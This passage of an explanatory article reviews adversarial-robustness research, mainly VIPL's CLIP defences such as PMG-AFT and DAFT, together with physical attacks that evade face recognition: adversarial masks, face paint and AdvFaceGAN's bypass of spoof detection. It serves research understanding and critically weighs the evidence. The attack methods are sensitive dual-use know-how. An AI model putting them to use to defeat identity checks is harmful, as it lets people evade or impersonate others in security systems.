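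Yuan and colleagues also designed two adaptive attacks on the attention weights. Both scored about 31% against the protected SegFormer, compared with 33.7% for their standard attack and 39.1% for AutoAttack. An adaptive attack that does worse than a general one is probably a poor attack, so these tests are weak evidence that RAM would withstand a good one. RAM's practical advantage is its shorter training time. On street scenes with untargeted attacks, it matched an adversarial training method that took about three times as long to train.

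### PMG-AFT: tying CLIP to its original

FullLoRA and RAM protect a model on the kind of data it was trained for. CLIP is useful mainly because it can classify images from datasets it was not trained on (zero-shot classification), so a defence for CLIP also has to work on those datasets.

The standard comparison method is TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023. It fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder so that each attacked image matches the description of its correct class better than the others. Wang and colleagues' method, PMG-AFT, keeps this as its first loss term and adds two more:

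$$L = L_{\text{robust}} + \alpha L_{\text{general}} + \beta L_{\text{clean}}$$

The second term measures how far the tuned model's class probabilities for an attacked image are from the original CLIP's for the same image. The third compares the tuned model's probabilities for the attacked and clean images. Both weights, α and β, are 1.

After fine-tuning on TinyImageNet, PMG-AFT had an average robust accuracy of 31.95% at ε = 1/255, 4.99 points higher than TeCoA's 26.96%. Its clean accuracy was 8.72 points higher. The 4.99-point gain is an average over 16 datasets, including TinyImageNet, where TeCoA did better, although the paper's abstract describes it as an average over 15 zero-shot datasets. On the other 15, the gain was about 5.8 points, 60% of which came from three sets of small images (CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and EuroSAT).

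The term that ties the method to the original model, and gives the method its name, mainly restored clean accuracy, raising it by 11.3 points and robust accuracy by 1.5. The third term, which doesn't involve the original model, raised robust accuracy by another 3.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.6.

Later comparisons found that PMG-AFT had a smaller lead over TeCoA, or none. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) stayed closest to the 2024 setting, again training on TinyImageNet and testing at ε = 1/255. PMG-AFT scored 28.8% and TeCoA 26.5%. In *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained both on ImageNet and tested them with AutoAttack at 4/255. On 13 unseen datasets, PMG-AFT scored 24.0% and TeCoA 23.0%. For the DAFT paper discussed below, VIPL's own researchers retrained both on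 COCO, a set of captioned everyday photographs. At 2/255, PMG-AFT scored 26.5% and TeCoA 26.9%.

The ImageNet and COCO tests used different training data and budgets from the 2024 tests, and the COCO test also used a larger model, so they do not show that the original measurement was wrong. Xing and colleagues' results give more reason for doubt. Undefended CLIP kept 42.2% accuracy on CIFAR10 under a ten-step attack in the 2024 tests, but only 0.7% in theirs under a ten-step attack with the same budget. They also found that how images are prepared strongly affects fine-tuned models' scores on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, the datasets that contributed much of PMG-AFT's original gain.

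### DAFT: adding captions

In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLIP's image encoder on whole captions instead of class labels, because a label such as "dog" gives little help to a model that has to describe a scene or answer questions about it. Their method, DAFT, has a visual loss and a semantic loss.

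The visual loss is the squared distance between the tuned encoder's features for the attacked image xₐ and the original encoder's features for the clean image x:

$$L_{\text{vis}} = \lVert F_{\text{ori}}(x) - F_\theta(x_a)\rVert_2^2$$

This is the same loss as in FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in 2024 and which uses no labels or captions. What DAFT adds is the semantic loss:

$$L_{\text{sem}} = \max\big(\cos(F_\theta(x_a), T_{\text{wrong}}) - \cos(F_\theta(x_a), T_{\text{right}}) + a,\; 0\big)$$

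T_right is the text encoder's representation of the image's own caption, T_wrong is its representation of the most similar caption among the other 63 in the batch, and cos is the cosine similarity. Suppose the attacked image has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.25 to the closest wrong one. With the margin a = 0.2, the loss is 0.25 − 0.30 + 0.2 = 0.15. It reaches zero only when the right caption leads by 0.2. The total loss is L_sem + 0.5 L_vis, which the attack maximises during training and the fine-tuning minimises.

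The tuned encoder can then replace LLaVA's original CLIP encoder without other changes to LLaVA, because the visual loss keeps the new features close to those LLaVA can already use.

Wang and colleagues trained every method on COCO. They tested classification on 11 other datasets. They also used LLaVA to test captioning on two datasets and question answering on four. Captions are scored with CIDEr, which measures how closely their wording matches captions written by people and can exceed 100. The other figures are percentages, and scores under attack are for ε = 2/255.

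| Encoder | Classification, clean | Classification, attacked | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.4 | 0.0 | 102.4 | 5.9 | 55.3 | 2.5 |
| TeCoA | 40.4 | 26.9 | 64.7 | 26.6 | 43.0 | 26.1 |
| PMG-AFT | 40.1 | 26.5 | 66.1 | 26.3 | 42.5 | 25.9 |
| FARE | 58.3 | 37.7 | 82.7 | 39.2 | 48.1 | 29.0 |
| DAFT | 57.4 | 38.9 | 80.8 | 41.5 | 47.5 | 30.1 |

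DAFT clearly improves on an undefended CLIP under attack, but it lowers clean accuracy by 19 points. On these averages, it would classify more images correctly than the original only if an attacker had altered more than about a third of them. The drop is especially large for reading text in pictures. LLaVA's clean score on TextVQA, which tests this, fell from 45.3% to 25.2%.

DAFT's lead over FARE is much less certain. It is 1.2 points in classification, and testing 1,000 images per dataset gives each average a standard error of about 0.4 points. If the two errors are independent, the lead is about two standard errors of the difference, so chance in the choice of test images probably doesn't explain all of it. Chance in training might, and Wang and colleagues report no repeated training runs that would test this. DAFT also leads FARE in captioning and question answering, and again in another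 LVLM, OpenFlamingo, but these tests reuse the fine-tuned encoders, so one unusually good training run could raise all the scores.

Nearly half of DAFT's lead over FARE in classification comes from EuroSAT, where DAFT scored 9.9% and FARE 3.7%. Without EuroSAT, the lead shrinks to about 0.7 points. The dataset has ten classes, so guessing would give about 10%. FARE's score on EuroSAT rose to 6.8% when the attack budget doubled from 2/255 to 4/255. This should not happen, because every change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 4/255. Either the test images differed or one of the attacks was too weak.

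DAFT's performance also depends on the weight of the visual loss, which Wang and colleagues set to the value that did best on the same tasks they used for the final results. At weights of 0.1 and 0.2, DAFT's classification score was below FARE's.

Two of the paper's tests of the caption loss are hard to interpret. One replaced captions with class labels, and robust accuracy fell from 38.9% to 26.5%. This version's scores are identical to PMG-AFT's on all three tasks, although PMG-AFT has different loss terms, so the test may not isolate the effect of captions. The other test used the least similar wrong caption instead of the most similar, and robust accuracy fell to 0.2%. The researchers explain that the caption loss became too easy to teach the model anything. But the visual loss would still have been active, and training with that loss alone gives 37.7% robust accuracy.

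The attacks on LLaVA were white-box and ran through the whole model, so they were a serious test. But they were mostly untargeted, and Wang and colleagues did not test DAFT against V-Attack, the group's own targeted method.

### Outside alternatives from 2025 and 2026

Xing and colleagues defend CLIP without fine-tuning. Their method, test-time counterattacks, relies on the fact that a little random noise moves the CLIP features of attacked images less than it moves those of clean images. The program adds noise to each image and measures how far its features shift. If the shift is at least 20% of the features' length, the program classifies the noisy image without further changes. Otherwise, it runs a short counterattack, changing the image to push its features as far as possible from where they were.

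At ε = 1/255, the counterattack raised CLIP's average robust accuracy on 16 datasets from 2.7% to 39.2% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.8 points. In the same tests, PMG-AFT had a robust accuracy of 28.8% and a clean accuracy 19 points below CLIP's. The attacker in these tests knew the model's parameters but not that the user would counterattack, and so knew all of PMG-AFT's defence but not the counterattack. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks have got around test-time defences for other models. Their 39.2% is therefore best read as protection against attackers who don't know about the defence, and it should not be ranked against the fine-tuned models' scores.

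CARE, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, is closer to DAFT because it also combines matching images to text with keeping image features stable. It trains two copies of CLIP's image encoder together, one with TeCoA's loss and one with FARE's. An extra loss keeps their outputs for clean images similar, and the final model is a running average of the two sets of parameters. As with DAFT, the gain over FARE is small. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, CARE scored 34.5% on 13 unseen datasets, against 32.4% for FARE and 31.9% for TeCoA. With LLaVA at the same budget, it beat FARE by 2.3 points in question answering and equalled it in captioning.

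Nguyen and colleagues' 13 datasets include all 11 that VIPL used, so their results can also be compared with DAFT's. On those 11 at ε = 2/255, their FARE model averages 45.9%, 7 points more than DAFT. The encoder has the same design and both groups trained with a budget of 4/255, but Nguyen and colleagues used ImageNet, which is much larger than COCO, and some different training settings. TeCoA gained even more, averaging 41.7% compared with 26.9% in VIPL's tests. It needs one correct label per image, which suits ImageNet better than COCO's crowded scenes. Wang and colleagues chose COCO because it has good captions and their computing resources were limited. Training every method on COCO made the comparison consistent but put TeCoA at a disadvantage. The training set and settings appear to affect the results several times more than the caption loss does.

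## Face recognition, physical attacks and privacy protection

Face recognition is VIPL's main field, and attackers can target it physically by wearing an adversarial example in front of a camera. In *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) attribute the interest in such attacks to their practicality and the severe threat they pose, as face recognition spreads through finance, the military and public safety.

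### How a system matches a face

A face recognition network turns a photograph of a face into a vector, typically a list of several hundred numbers. Training pulls the vectors for one person's photographs towards the same direction and pushes those of different people apart. To enrol someone, the system stores that person's vector. It then compares the vector from each new photograph with the stored ones, usually by cosine similarity:

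$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The result lies between −1 and 1. The system picks the stored person with the highest similarity but reports a match only if that similarity exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, the system had stored (1, 0) for Anna and (0, 1) for Ben, and the threshold were 0.5. Three photographs of Anna might then give these results:

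| Photograph of Anna | Vector | Similarity to Anna | Similarity to Ben | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | Anna |
| Dodging | (0.28, −0.96) | 0.28 | −0.96 | unknown |
| Impersonation | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.96 | Ben |

To dodge recognition, Anna only has to produce a vector far enough from her own stored one. Impersonation is harder because the vector has to be close to Ben's. A lower threshold makes dodging harder but impersonation easier. At 0.2, the dodging attempt would fail. At 0.97, the impersonation would fail, but the system would also reject Anna's unaltered photograph. Operators therefore choose the threshold according to which mistake is worse for them. They often describe it by its false acceptance rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts as matches.

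### VIPL's recognition systems

In 2016, VIPL released its own face recognition system, a ten-layer convolutional network described in *VIPLFaceNet* (Liu, Kan and colleagues, 2016). The group published the code under a licence that allows commercial use. The network scored 98.60% on LFW, then the standard test for deciding whether two photographs show the same person, which amounts to about 84 mistakes in 6,000 pairs. Google's FaceNet had already reached 99.63% after training on 200 million photographs, so the appeal of VIPLFaceNet was its speed, at about 150 milliseconds per face on a desktop processor, and its openness, since few open-source systems existed at the time.

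On its undated page about Shan, VIPL reports that Huawei's phones and cloud photo album have used the team's face recognition. VIPL's industrial partners include Baidu, Samsung, Qualcomm, China Mobile and the insurer Ping An. The same page lists video surveillance as an application of the team's methods for tracking pedestrians and recognising them again on another camera.

More recent work, including *Instance-Consistent Fair Face Recognition* (2025), concerns fairness. One source of unfairness is the use of a single match threshold for everybody, which produces more false matches among people whose faces the network separates less well.

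### Why printed patterns are harder to make work

A digital attack sets each pixel value exactly, but a printed pattern is distorted before it reaches the network. The printer only approximates its colours, the pattern bends around the wearer's face, and the camera records it at some angle, distance and brightness. The system then crops and rescales the face. A change of 4/255 would be lost in these distortions, so physical attackers usually use strong, visible patterns confined to one region, such as a mask or glasses frames.

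The usual remedy is to simulate the distortions and look for a pattern that works on average across them, an approach called expectation over transformations. For dodging, the attacker's problem is

$$\min_{m}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\cos\big(f(R_t(m,x)),\,e_x\big)\Big]$$

Here m is the pattern, x is a photograph of a face and t is a random choice of conditions such as lighting and position. R draws the pattern onto the face under those conditions, f is the recognition network and eₓ is the person's stored vector. The pattern that minimises this average may not be the best one for any single photograph, but it relies less on one exact pose or lighting condition. How well it works in the real world still depends on how closely R imitates real printing, faces and cameras.

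### The adaptive patch attack and NatMask

VIPL's robustness team applied its attack research to face recognition in *Adaptive Adversarial Patch Attack on Face Recognition Models* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a paper for the biometrics conference IJCB. Two of its authors, Yuan and Zhang, also worked on the attention cap that protects segmentation models from adversarial patches.

NatMask (natural adversarial mask) goes further towards practical use. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences (UCAS) lists the paper as by Tianxin Xie, Hu Han, Shan and Chen, published in the journal TPAMI in March 2025. The account below follows the laboratory's own summary, VIPL (2025), which does not include success rates or the number of people in the physical trials.

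The method generates a face mask whose pattern misleads recognition systems but looks like an ordinary design. It has three main parts:

- 3D face reconstruction estimates the shape of the face in a photograph, so that the program can fit the pattern to the nose, cheeks and chin.
- Differentiable rendering draws the masked face using only calculations that have a gradient. The program can therefore work out how each point of the pattern affects the network's similarity score, and adjust the pattern accordingly.
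- Identity-aware style injection is the part that VIPL credits with making the masks work on unfamiliar models. In image generation, "style" usually means colours and textures, so the name suggests that the method blends features linked to a particular identity into the pattern. The summary does not explain the mechanism.

Xie and colleagues tested the masks on two face datasets, four public recognition models and three commercial services not named in the summary. For the physical trials, they printed the patterns on paper and attached them to regular masks. VIPL reports that these masks were much more effective than regular ones for both dodging and impersonation, and that they worked on models the researchers had no access to.

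A regular mask is a weak baseline for impersonation because it is not designed to resemble a particular person. It is a fairer baseline for dodging, since any mask hides part of the face. The commercial tests are further evidence that the patterns transfer beyond public research models. But a commercial interface compares pictures that a user submits, so the tests cover the recognition model but not the cameras, spoof detection or staff of an installed system.

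Raters found faces with NatMask patterns more natural than faces altered by other adversarial methods, which supports the claim that NatMask is less conspicuous than its competitors. VIPL also states that the masks look as normal as regular ones, but the comparison with other attacks can't establish this. The ratings were of face images, so they don't show whether a guard standing nearby would notice the printed paper.

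### Two outside trials on people

In *Adversarial Mask*, Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021) designed a single pattern meant to hide any wearer. They had 15 men and 15 women walk along a corridor in front of a network camera, once with each of several masks and once without a mask. The face recognition system used a similarity threshold of 0.38, which gave a false acceptance rate of 1%. To reduce false alarms, it identified a person only after recognising them in at least 7 of 10 consecutive frames.

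When participants wore no mask, the system recognised them in 74.8% of the frames that contained a detected face. An ordinary blue mask lowered this to 53.0%, and the adversarial pattern lowered it to 5.7% on fabric and 4.6% on paper. Under the 7-in-10 rule, the fabric mask concealed 29 of the 30 people, while no control mask concealed more than five.

One of the control masks showed the lower half of a woman's face. The system recognised its wearers in only 28.4% of frames but still identified at least 25 of the 30, because it only had to recognise each wearer during one stretch of the walk. A pattern that prevents recognition in most individual photographs may therefore fail against a camera that records continuously.

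The live system ran the same network that Zolfi and colleagues had used to design the pattern, so this was a white-box attack. They also cut the faces out of the recordings and ran them through other networks, with similar results. All the networks in the study were ResNet variants, so this was a weak test of transferability.

They then tried a simple countermeasure, using a program to cover the adversarial mask in the recorded frames with a digital picture of a standard blue one. The recognition rate rose from 5.7% to 57.3%, slightly above the rate for a real blue mask. An operator could do this without knowing the adversarial mask's pattern.

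Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, used face paint instead of a mask. They optimised simple stripes and chevrons, painted them on 20 people and took 1,120 photographs, some without the paint, in five poses and at two distances. They then tested ten recognition models on matching photographs of the same person.

The best pattern lowered average accuracy from 99.5% to 80.2%. A random pattern lowered it to 94.9%, so about three quarters of the drop came from optimising the pattern. The effect was far smaller than in simulation, where the researchers used an image generator to add the same pattern to photographs of other people and average accuracy was 26.2%.

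Accuracy also varied widely between models. It was 48.7% and 55.3% for two versions of FaceNet but stayed above 90% for five of the ten models, including all three transformers. One of the transformers, TransFace, still recognised 90.7% of the real painted faces, even though Borsukiewicz and colleagues had optimised the pattern against it. Here, moving from simulation to real paint therefore weakened the attack more than any lack of access to the model did.

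| | Zolfi and colleagues | Borsukiewicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 | 20 |
| Pattern | printed mask | face paint |
| Recording | video in a corridor | posed photographs in even light |
| Models | live test on the model used for the design | ten, including the one used for the design |
| Recognition without a pattern | 74.8% of frames | 99.5% of comparisons |
| Recognition with a random pattern | 54.8% | 94.9% |
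| Recognition with the best pattern | 4.6% | 80.2% |

The percentages measure different things, so the table can't be used to rank the two methods. The mask had the advantage of replacing the lower half of the face, whereas paint leaves the features visible, and it was tested on a system that already missed a quarter of the frames without any mask. Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested paint under conditions that made recognition easy, with sharp pictures, only 20 people and thresholds tuned on those people's unpainted photographs.

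### From small trials to deployed systems

The main weakness of these trials is the narrow range of conditions they tested, rather than the number of participants. With 29 successes in 30 attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the mask's success rate runs from about 83% to almost 100%. But that interval applies only to similar people walking past the same camera, with the same network and the same rule. It doesn't account for the differences between that corridor and an airport. The 1,120 photographs of 20 people also aren't 1,120 independent trials, because many of them show the same faces, and often the same painted pattern.

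Real systems could be easier to dodge than the ones in the trials. At a false acceptance rate of 1%, comparing one face with a list of 1,000 strangers would produce about ten false matches. A large search therefore needs a stricter threshold, so a smaller drop in similarity is enough to hide someone. For this reason, Borsukiewicz and colleagues expect their patterns to work better in such searches. They add that several participants could not unlock their phones with Face ID while their faces were painted. This is suggestive, but they did not count the failures or test the phones systematically.

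Other features of a deployed system favour the operator, who may have several cameras, many frames of each person and a countermeasure such as the digital blue mask. A small trial can show that a pattern survives printing and photography and that a particular kind of system is vulnerable to it. To estimate how often the pattern would defeat a deployed system, researchers would have to test it on that system, with the system's own threshold, cameras and list of people.

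### Spoof detection

Many systems also use spoof detection to check whether the face in front of the camera is live. If someone holds up a photograph of another person, the recognition network correctly matches the face in the photograph, and the spoof detector has to detect that it isn't live. With an adversarial mask, a live person is present but the network matches them to the wrong identity. Borsukiewicz and colleagues cite AT3D, an earlier method whose 3D-printed face coverings could evade both recognition and spoof detection.

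*AdvFaceGAN* (2025) gets around the live check by attacking the stored photograph. The attacker submits an altered picture that the network matches to two people, then stands in front of the camera. The spoof detector does not stop this attack because the face at the camera is real. The method succeeded in about 60% of attempts against three commercial services at a false acceptance rate of 0.01%, far stricter than the 1% in the corridor test. An organisation can make this attack harder by taking the enrolment photograph itself.

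VIPL has worked on spoof detectors for years. UCAS lists papers from 2020 and 2021 by Guoqing Wang, Han, Shan and Chen on "cross-domain" detection, which must still work when the camera, the lighting or the type of fake differs from those in the training data. This is difficult because a detector can learn the traces of one camera or printer instead of general signs of a fake. The 2020 method learns from several domains and tries to separate the useful features from those specific to each domain. The 2021 method adapts a detector to a new domain without labelled examples. "Adversarial" in the 2021 paper's title refers to training networks against each other, not to adversarial examples.

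Han, a co-author of NatMask, worked on the subject before joining the institute in 2015. Han's 2015 paper on spoof detection, written with Di Wen and Anil Jain, won a best paper award from the IEEE Signal Processing Society.

### Protecting photographs from malicious edits

The same kind of perturbation can protect a photograph from diffusion-based editing programs, which change a picture according to a written instruction and can put a real person into a false scene. A small perturbation added before the owner posts the photograph online can make such edits fail. This defense faces the same obstacle as an attack on a classifier, because the owner does not know which model an abuser will use.

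VIPL (2026) describes a method for this problem by Zhang, Shuai Dong, Shan and Chen, called TDAE. It has one component for the image and one for the text:

- The image component looks for a perturbation in a "flat" region, where small changes to the perturbation hardly affect how well it works. The idea is that moving to another editing model has a similar effect to a small change, so a perturbation that depends on precise values is more likely to fail there.
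- The text component regularly searches for an internal representation of the instruction that makes the protected photograph come out like an edit of the original, which would defeat the protection. It then updates the perturbation to withstand that representation as well, and repeats.

The second component resembles adversarial training, but it strengthens an image instead of a model. VIPL reports better protection than earlier methods, both against the editing model used to compute the perturbation and against other editing models, but its summary gives no numbers.

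### Two uses of one technique

VIPL presents NatMask as a way to protect people from being identified without their consent. Evading face recognition can also defeat checks that most people would consider legitimate. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense strategies* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) lists phone unlocking, financial transactions and border control among the uses at risk.

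Which attack is dangerous depends on what the system is for. If Anna dodges the check on her own phone, it stays locked and she mainly inconveniences herself, but someone who impersonates her can read her messages. When police compare a crowd with a list of wanted people, dodging is enough to defeat the search. The same pattern protects a peaceful protester from those cameras in the same way.

VIPL counts impersonation as a privacy measure, but it is harder to justify than making the system report an unknown person, which affects nobody else. If a mask makes the system identify the wearer as a real person in its database, the system records that person at a place they never visited.

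Borsukiewicz and colleagues respond to the objection about misuse by noting that covering the face is usually simpler and hides a person better. They see their patterns as a way to make mass surveillance harder, not as complete anonymity. Their argument about misuse is convincing for bold face paint, which attracts attention. It is weaker for NatMask, because a criminal could value its ordinary look as much as a protester would. The technique also has uses beyond civilian privacy. The Luxembourg Army funded the face paint study, which mentions military applications.

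VIPL builds face recognition systems and also develops ways to evade them. This helps its recognition work because the laboratory can use its own masks in adversarial training, a defence suggested by Zolfi and colleagues. But publishing a mask method also helps developers build systems that resist it, which is a drawback for people who rely on the mask for privacy. They can at least switch to a newer mask, whereas a protected photograph keeps the perturbation it had when its owner posted it, and an abuser who has saved a copy can wait for a better editing model.
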